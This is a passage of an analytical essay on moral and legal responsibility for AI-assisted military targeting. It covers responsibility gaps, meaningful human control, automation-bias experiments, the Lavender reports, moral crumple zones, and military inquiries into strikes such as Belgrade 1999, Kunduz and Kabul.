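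This doesn't settle whether the commander deserves blame. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologize, but if the risk was worth taking and the leader was careful, the leader is not to blame. Himmelreich's argument shows that someone has to answer for the use of a dangerous machine, but it allows that no one may be at fault for deaths that follow from a reasonable risk. He also leaves open how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk someone accepted.

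### Naming someone in advance

Other critics dispute the premise that no one else meets the conditions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem because responsibility need not rest on one person. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever the machine does.

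A blank check would give victims someone who must answer to them, and the person signing it a strong reason to reject a badly tested weapon. But signing it does not make that person at fault for a failure, and punishing a signatory who took every reasonable precaution would be the same injustice to military personnel that Sparrow warned about.

One can also accept the gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a version of this view by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. On this view, well-built bridges sometimes collapse with no one to blame, and we tolerate this if the builders made the risk as low as feasible and did not impose it unfairly on some people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas the dispute over AI is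 about what counts as reasonable care.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller notes that a human soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, so in his view AI raises a new concern only if it makes such cases more common. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that this lack of accountability already exists but does not think anyone should accept it as inevitable. She asks whether armed forces use the word "mistake" to conceal failures in the targeting process. Her suspicion is reasonable, because the last person in a chain can make an honest error even when others were careless.

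### When software recommends and a person approves

Sparrow wrote that human approval of every attack would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, though he expected the speed of combat to eventually force people out of the decision. An officer who approves each strike has the control that the drone's commander lacked. By Himmelreich's definition, the officer controls the strike because it happens only if the officer approves it. Any argument that the officer is blameless must therefore rest mainly on what the officer could have known.

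Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. A computer works out the markings from radar and other sensors, and the pilot has no time to check them. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a marking is wrong. The answer seems to be no, unless there was some sign of trouble, because the pilot controls the weapon but cannot tell whether the marking is correct. Someone reviewing a fixed site days before a strike has a weaker excuse, because there may be time to ask for another image.

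Matthias considered asking an expert to verify each result from a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but dismissed the idea because the program was meant for places with no expert. A military headquarters does have experts, but it may have far too few for the number of targets. The approving officer may then have a good excuse for not checking each one. The people who set the number of targets and the size of the staff do not have that excuse, because they could have foreseen that nobody would have time to check.

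### Four kinds of gap

The argument so far has been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems, all of which can arise without a machine that learns.

A *culpability gap* exists when something goes wrong but nobody deserves the blame. For example, a recognition program might label an ambulance as an armored vehicle because of an unusual pattern of dust, even though its developers had tested it thoroughly. The operator might have neither time nor reason to doubt the label.

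A *moral accountability gap* exists if people cannot explain their reasons to one another. This kind of accountability requires only an explanation. For example, a commander might ask why the software ranked a warehouse above a bridge, and neither the targeteer nor the engineer who installed the program can say. A *public accountability gap* exists if officials cannot give an explanation they owe to a body that can judge them, which is closer to what people usually mean by accountability. A legislative committee might ask about the same warehouse and learn only that a contractor treats its ranking method as a trade secret.

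The last kind, the *active responsibility gap*, concerns the future. It exists if people are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of users of a new AI-based weapon who know that they must obey international law, but use the weapon illegally because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

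Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. An explanation of the program's rankings would help the targeteer answer the commander, but the legislators would learn nothing if it stayed secret. The military might punish the right officer in a closed hearing and never tell the victims' families what happened.

### Many hands and organizational blame

The problem of many hands can arise without a machine. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. He rejected the usual answers, which assign responsibility either by rank or to the group as a whole. He proposed asking instead what each person caused and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

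Rejecting poor excuses removes some of the difficulty. One of the most common in organizations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson shows that if this excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, leaving no one responsible. He would count a person's act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on that act had no one else done enough to produce it.

He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but quite possible to say who skipped a standard safety precaution. The same method helps with air strikes. Bo cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The targeteer believes the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander believes the intelligence was good.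 Both can point elsewhere when asked who killed the civilians, but less easily when asked who wrote down the estimate and who accepted it.

Thompson concedes that even a thorough search may find individual faults that, taken together, are smaller than the harm. Twelve people who were each slightly careless are not as guilty as one person who deliberately killed 150. The rest of the blame might seem to belong to the organization.

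The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, argues that military organizations should count as moral agents. Many civilian deaths that armed forces call accidents result from their rules, procedures and training, which shape what individual soldiers can do. An organization can keep using a dangerous procedure long after the people who wrote it have left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how we could prevent such serious harms if we never held groups responsible.

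One objection to holding an organization responsible is that it cannot feel guilt or shame. Another is that doing so is unfair to its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes that punishing a whole group for the wrongs of a few conflicts with the idea that people answer for their own voluntary acts. Thompson adds that penalties imposed on an organization fall on its members anyway, and that blaming only the organization treats them all as equally guilty or equally innocent.

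A government can condemn or fine an organization and make it change without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Thompson accepts this but objects to stopping there. The main example in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission chose not to assign individual blame and wrote of a "failure of imagination". As a result, he argues, its report did not show which offices needed to change. An organization can reasonably be blamed for a bad arrangement that no single member had the power to fix, but investigators can know that no one had that power only after they have looked for people who did.

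### A stale record

Suppose a target database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, and software puts the building on a list of proposed targets. Matthias's argument does not cover this case because it assumes that people cannot predict or control the machine's behavior. He wrote that facts stored as explicit symbols can be inspected at any time and corrected if necessary, and a building's function code is such a fact. Anyone who read the record and knew the planners' priorities could have predicted the result. At Minab, moreover, people approved the target and launched the missiles.

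A stale record could still lead to a strike for which no one is to blame. If the school had moved in a week before the strike and no image or report showed the change, perhaps no one would have been at fault for not knowing. But the Minab record was out of date for about nine years, and satellite images showed the change for most of that time, so it is much harder to believe that no one was at fault.

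The remaining difficulty is that knowledge and control lay with different people. The 2019 analyst had recognized the school but had no known say over the strike, while the senior officer in CNN's account could have stopped it but may have known only that the information was old. We therefore can't say that this officer knowingly attacked a school, only ask whether the officer approved a strike on information that needed checking. By Devitt's definitions, doing so would be reckless if the officer foresaw the danger to civilians and did nothing about it, and negligent if the danger was probable and the officer never considered it.

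Between 2019 and the strike, reviewers left the entry unchanged and officials left the databases unconnected. Each can say, perhaps rightly, that someone else should have caught the error, but that does not excuse any of them.

The public does not know who was at fault at Minab, but that does not mean no one was, so the published facts do not establish a culpability gap. There is a public accountability gap as long as the Pentagon withholds its findings. There may also have been an active responsibility gap before the strike. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, while Palantir says this was not its responsibility. If no one had clearly given the task to a person, the officials who divided up the work are among those who should explain why.

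## What a human reviewer needs in order to be responsible

An officer who must approve every strike can stop any of them, but may approve them without being able to tell a good target from a bad one. It is then unclear what the officer is responsible for. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

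### When approval counts as a decision

One way to test an approval is to ask whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the key fact had been different. Suppose a reviewer approves the harbor compound as a naval barracks. If the same reviewer, with the same file and the same half hour, would probably have refused had the building been a school, then the reviewer did decide that it was a barracks. A reviewer who would have approved it either way decided something narrower, such as that the paperwork was complete.

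To pass this test, a reviewer needs information from outside the record under review. For the compound, that could be a recent photograph, a business listing or a call to an analyst who follows the town. Two documents that both copy the database count as one source. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A reviewer who has only the record can decide and intervene but cannot sense what the building has become.

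The reviewer also needs time. If examining one site properly takes 20 minutes, one person can examine 24 sites in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 1,000 sites would take 42 shifts. A headquarters with 42 trained reviewers could finish in a day, while one with four would need more than ten days.

A competent reviewer can read an aerial image and knows what the software does and does not check. A reviewer who wrongly believes the software compares every record with new imagery will see no reason to make the comparison by hand.

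The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, so that a "no" stops the strike at least until someone else has looked at the problem. The agencies that vote in US target vetting don't have this authority, because a commander can strike regardless of their vote. They are therefore responsible for the quality of their advice, but not for the decision. Formal authority also does little if nobody uses it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

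Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a target without being punished, even if the target later proves valid, as long as they state a reason. Armed forces can fairly worry that a nervous reviewer might spare a missile launcher that kills people the next day. But the commander can still overrule the reviewer, and is then the one who made the decision.

Each of these conditions can be partly met. With five minutes and an old photograph, a reviewer might be expected to notice a red cross on a hospital roof but not a school that had moved into a former barracks. A reviewer who knows that the conditions are not met can also say so. A reviewer who certifies a check that never took place is at fault for the false certification, however little time there was.

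### Control and command

Many people in the debate over autonomous weapons first proposed keeping a person "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that including a person does not make that person effective, particularly when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Diplomats and scholars therefore began to ask for *meaningful human control*, though they have never agreed on a definition.

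*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, planners have a reason to strike a barracks and a much stronger reason to spare a school. If the barracks becomes a school, a system that tracks their reasons will stop proposing it as a target. A system that relies on an outdated record will keep proposing it, even though no component has malfunctioned and the planners never wanted to hit a school.

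The tracing condition requires that an outcome trace back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must have understood what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Being responsible at an earlier moment is enough, as with the drunk driver.

This account suits target databases better than "human in the loop" does, because it covers people, records and software together. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whose reasons count. A commander who would accept ten civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters and a critic who would accept none will judge the same system differently.

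The account is also hard to turn into a checklist. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on earlier reviews to list four common elements of more practical definitions:

- training, along with clear and reliable information from the system
- the means and the time to intervene
- a well-tested system that behaves predictably
- a framework of accountability that covers the system's whole life

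This list overlaps with the conditions for real review but leaves out an important one. It requires the system to inform the operator well, but it does not require a source of information outside the system.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with *meaningful human command*. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed of autonomous machines and fails when an enemy jams communications. Western armies already practice "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to proceed. Under the proposal, a machine could be one of those subordinates. Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme in which people authorize a machine's actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care.

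Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the commander approves the detour only after the vehicle has started it. The late approval works in the story because the soldier arrives alive, but if a missile exceeded its limits, approval after launch would not help the people it hit.

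The case for command is weaker for fixed sites than for vehicles under fire, because a decision about a building can wait and no one is jamming the analyst's access to the file. But the idea could still help assign responsibility at a headquarters. A commander might order that no site go on the list if its newest image is more than six months old, and would then be answerable for that limit and any exception. This is more honest than treating each of 1,000 hurried approvals as a separate judgment.

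### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer with time and information may still defer to the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The overreliance on Maven that officials reported before the Minab strike was an error of omission. Experiments so far have mostly tested errors of commission.

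*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from two studies, the first with 135 university students and the second with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each picture as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

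The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first study and 67 percent in the second. In the first study, 72 percent of initial answers were correct, but only 54 percent of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance.

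But these participants were unsure and had no way to check. Those who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held firm. It is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing to follow a partner who seems capable. The findings are therefore most relevant to reviewers who have no independent information. We can't infer from them how often a trained analyst with a clear image would defer, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The studies also had no human adviser for comparison, so we don't know whether participants would have deferred to a confident colleague just as often.

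*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command center, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war. The assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48 percent of the cadets shifted their answer toward this advice, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the assistant then advised them to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had shifted changed their answer again.

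This suggests that advice can sway people whoever gives it, though the group was small. But a dilemma of this kind has no correct answer, so the study can't measure whether cadets catch mistakes. Some may simply have found the new consideration persuasive.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answers. After AI advice, about 20 percent of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched, compared with 25 percent of those with somewhat more background and 16 percent of those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore increase people's trust in it, while greater familiarity may reduce that trust. However, the participants were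 members of the public, and switching was not always a mistake, because the researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

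They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that the cadets were no better than the other group at accepting help. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch. It is based on 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce.

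The cadets' advantage is encouraging, but it may not come from their training. They volunteered, did better in practice rounds, and took the survey three years after the public did. They also did not face the pressure of an officer with a long list of targets and a commander waiting. The cadets switched their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively. That is sensible when the adviser is interpreting the picture, but testing a targeting program does little to show whether someone updated the record it uses.

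Two studies come closer to serving officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey measures attitudes, and officers who say they are cautious may still miss errors. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 192 people, including 43 students at a graduate school for military officers. Participants looked at 21 images labeled by a simulated AI program, without being told that it was right only 48 percent of the time. Those who had to record whether they agreed with each label were afterward more willing to delegate the work to AI than those who only had to acknowledge it.

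If that result holds for real staff, a compulsory "agree" button could increase reviewers' trust in the software they are meant to check. But Humr and Canan measured willingness to delegate rather than missed errors, and most of their participants were online workers. Another common proposal is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's output. All participants in the Holbrook and the Horowitz and Kahn experiments did this, and many still changed their answers. None of these experiments tested working targeting staff on realistic files containing known errors, which would be the most important test.

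### Errors that the reviewer cannot see

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can miss an error in their own source. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors they can see. If they can see all 20, they catch 14, and six wrong targets remain.

Now suppose that 16 of the 20 errors come from a stale record, and that the reviewers check the targets against the same record. They can see only the other four errors. They catch 70 percent of those, or 2.8 on average, and miss 1.2, so an average of 17.2 wrong targets remain. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they now catch 14 percent of all the errors instead of 70 percent.

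A second reviewer hardly helps. Even if they independently catch 70 percent of the visible errors that the first one missed, 16.36 errors remain. A flawless reviewer would still leave the 16 that are not visible in the description. Several signatures on a file can therefore give a false impression of safety if everyone who signed it read the same description.

New information helps much more. Suppose all 16 stale records are among the 200 oldest, and analysts get a fresh image of each of those 200 sites, which are only a fifth of the total. If they catch 70 percent of the 16 errors, 4.8 remain, and adding the 1.2 from the other group brings the total back to six.

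By the same arithmetic, a commander can misjudge how good the review is. If trainers test the staff with planted mistakes that are visible in the file, the staff will catch 70 percent of them, and the commander will expect six wrong targets to get through when about 17 will. If the reviewers also reject 5 percent of the 980 valid targets, they hold up 49 good targets to stop about three bad ones. A commander could easily conclude that they are being obstructive, and reviewers who know this may reject fewer targets.

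### The reports about Lavender

One heavily disputed case of hurried approval involves Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one reviewer could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

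The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the person met the legal definition and the military's own further restrictions.

Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote and do not discuss the evidence.

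The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can require an independent examination that some officers, under pressure, skip. The 20 seconds may also have come at the end of a longer process in which someone else had studied the person properly, which would make a quick final look defensible. The officer's account alone can't show what happened before the file arrived, and the military has not published records that would.

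If no one had examined the case earlier, the reviewer did not decide in those 20 seconds that the person was a fighter. Confirming that the person was a man might reveal that a man's phone had passed to his wife, but it would not distinguish a militant from a civil servant with the same name. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the confidence levels, the important decision came earlier, when commanders set the level the system had to reach. An error rate of 10 percent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrong identifications, though not everyone on the list was targeted in a strike. Whoever accepted such a rate would be responsible for accepting it, however long the last reviewer spent on each name.

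### Trained staff with AI and people alone

Supporters of these systems can concede that human review is imperfect but argue that people without AI do worse. They can point to 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A crew that trusted the system more might have held its fire. The West Point results also suggest that people who know something about AI and about the task can resist much of the bad advice AI gives them.

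This may well be right about error rates, but the experiments can't establish it, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, and in most cases it was wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly buy a system that unreliable. To find out whether a good system helps on balance, researchers would have to give the same trained staff the same files with and without it.

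A more accurate system also makes it harder for the reviewer to stay skeptical. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, 49 of every 50 proposals were correct, and a person who has just approved 49 good targets would find it harder to doubt the next one. Total errors could still fall because the machine makes so few, but the reviewer would deserve less of the credit and would be less likely to catch the errors the machine did make.

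A lower error rate alone does not show that fewer civilians will die, because AI may also increase the number of targets. If staff prepare 200 targets without AI and 3 percent are wrong, they produce six wrong targets. If AI halves the error rate but lets the same staff prepare 1,000, they produce 15. The extra strikes could still save lives overall by shortening the war, but that claim needs its own evidence.

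Proof that trained staff using AI made fewer mistakes would give a commander a good justification for the arrangement, but it would not show that the person who approves a strike is responsible for an error in the file. That person might still be unable to recognize that a particular target is a school. AI could help with that too, if armed forces used it to bring in other sources and not only to prepare longer target lists.

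## Who is blamed after a failure

A reviewer who had no way of finding the error in a file may still be blamed for approving it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest person.

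The opposite error is to blame the algorithm, so that nobody who chose it, supplied its data or set its limits has to answer for the result.

### How an operator comes to take the blame

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators made the accident worse only because their instruments misled them, as an outdated record misleads the officer who reads it.

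Certification rules can create a moral crumple zone before any accident. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish explains that under US standards an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. The same problem would arise if the developers of a targeting system counted it as working whenever it accurately displayed the database.

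Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, but its technicians largely escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicized accident.

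Devitt applies the idea to soldiers, warning that armed forces may "cook" their good apples by putting conscientious people in positions where they can't properly judge a machine's advice. Some may take blame they don't deserve, and others may blame themselves and suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by one's part in a war.

### Comparing blame with control

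Comparing each person's share of the blame with their share of control can reveal either error. Control depends on what the person could have found out and changed in the time available. Suppose a reviewer with four minutes per site and no recent images could have caught one in ten outdated records, while the officer who set that pace could have caught seven in ten by ordering new images of the oldest sites. If the reviewer loses their job and the officer faces no consequences, the reviewer is a moral crumple zone, and the next reviewer under the same conditions will also miss nine in ten outdated records.

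Investigators can test whether an account of a failure blames the algorithm in place of people by tracing the machine's output back to those who chose its purpose, data and settings. In the same example, a spokesperson might say that the software put the site on the list. That may be true, but the officer who had most of the control escapes blame because the statement leaves them out.

Real inquiries can't measure control this precisely, and control isn't the only thing that matters. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Devitt adds that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before, and that the remaining driver was on her phone. The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserved some blame. But she bore all of the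 criminal blame. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had controlled the software, the brakes and the size of the crew, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### What experiments show about blame

People are surprisingly willing to blame machines. Kneer and Christen tested this with a story based on Sparrow's example. After exclusions, they had 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others read that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions.

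Participants thought the act equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, but their average rating for it was still above the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, though less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. The average rating for the general and the pilot together, whether the pilot was human or AI, was about the same in both versions.

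In Kneer and Christen's study, participants blamed the general more when a machine was involved, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command in such cases. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues that better supports this conclusion, because superiors in it escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. Kneer and Christen's participants rated the general and the pilot separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame, so their study can't show whether blaming the machine helped the general.

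Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. They analyzed answers from 200 US residents in one study and 194 in another. Each participant read eight short cases, four involving a human and four an AI program. The human or program advised a judge in the first study and made the decision in the second.

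Participants blamed the program and the human about equally, and gave little blame to either. But they assigned more of the task to humans, who they thought had more authority, more of the necessary skill and a stronger obligation to protect defendants or prevent new crimes. The first study is the closer match to a decision-support system, but Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, so it doesn't show whether the judge who followed the program's advice would have received less blame.

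Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers how responsible they themselves felt. The 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble and had seven seconds to choose a remedy. A simulated AI system had blocked the options it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. In the last round, every option led to a crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they understood less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. In the earlier rounds, those with one option made the best decisions, because the system never blocked the right answer. Restricting options can thus improve results while leaving the overseer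 feeling less responsible for them. The paper is inconsistent on whether the restrictions also changed how responsible participants held the AI.

An officer who can only approve or reject the one target on the screen is in a similar position, and may feel less responsible than someone choosing among several. But the officer may be no less responsible, especially if rejecting the target would have prevented the strike. In the experiment, by contrast, rejecting every option could not save the drone.

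None of the three studies included military staff or a mistake caused by outdated data. Officers learn that commanders are responsible for what their units do, which might make officers less inclined to blame a machine. Inquiry boards also have evidence and rules that survey participants lack. The findings probably apply better to the public, whose first reaction can pressure a government to name a culprit or let it avoid naming one.

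### Four military inquiries

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding about 20. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 meters away. CIA director George Tenet testified about the mistake in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

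A CIA officer had the target agency's street address but not its coordinates, so he worked them out from three maps, using a land-navigation method too imprecise for air strikes. The databases should have exposed the error but still listed the embassy at its former address, four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had since visited the new building, but nobody had updated the databases. Military reviewers checked the coordinates against a database entry that repeated the original mistake.

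An intelligence officer who heard of the target by chance remembered that the supply agency was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He called again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way, but staff there say they understood him to mean the building was still a legitimate target.

The CIA fired one mid-level employee over the Chinese embassy bombing and warned or reprimanded six others, including a senior officer and four managers, according to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) puts the total disciplined at eight. CIA director George Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns about the target early on, The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them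 scapegoats, and an operative later sued, saying the agency had "falsely blamed" mid- and lower-ranking staff (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*).

The lawyer was only partly right. Whoever chose the navigation method had real control over the result, and the reprimands reached managers too. But the announced penalties covered only CIA staff, although reviewers at the military's European Command and the Joint Staff had also missed the error. Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure, but he kept his job. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had listed the state of the databases among his main concerns in a secret document two months before the bombing. The databases could not have been repaired in that time, but there was time to warn people preparing targets not to rely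 on them.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were too broad, the jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot after the system mistook his plane for a ballistic missile.

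A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. It also reported that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles in skies where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The US military announced no punishment at any level for either shootdown. It was fair not to punish the crew that shot down the Tornado, given how little they could check in a minute. But the people who wrote the classification criteria and designed the training had far more time. Calling the deaths a system failure is accurate, but it amounts to blaming the algorithm if nobody examines those people's choices.

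In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had been looking for a nearby building held by the Taliban. They had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and some of their communications had failed. When the coordinates they received led to an open field, they picked a large building that seemed to fit the description. They sent its coordinates to headquarters shortly before firing, but staff there didn't notice that they matched the hospital on their no-strike list.

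The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counseling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command, and no one faced criminal charges. Doctors Without Borders considered this far too lenient for 42 deaths. But the military also disciplined people at headquarters, who had the list that the aircraft's crew lacked.

The drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 led to no penalties. Analysts had followed an aid worker's white car for about eight hours and interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, along with poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss.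 He found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendation that nobody be punished.

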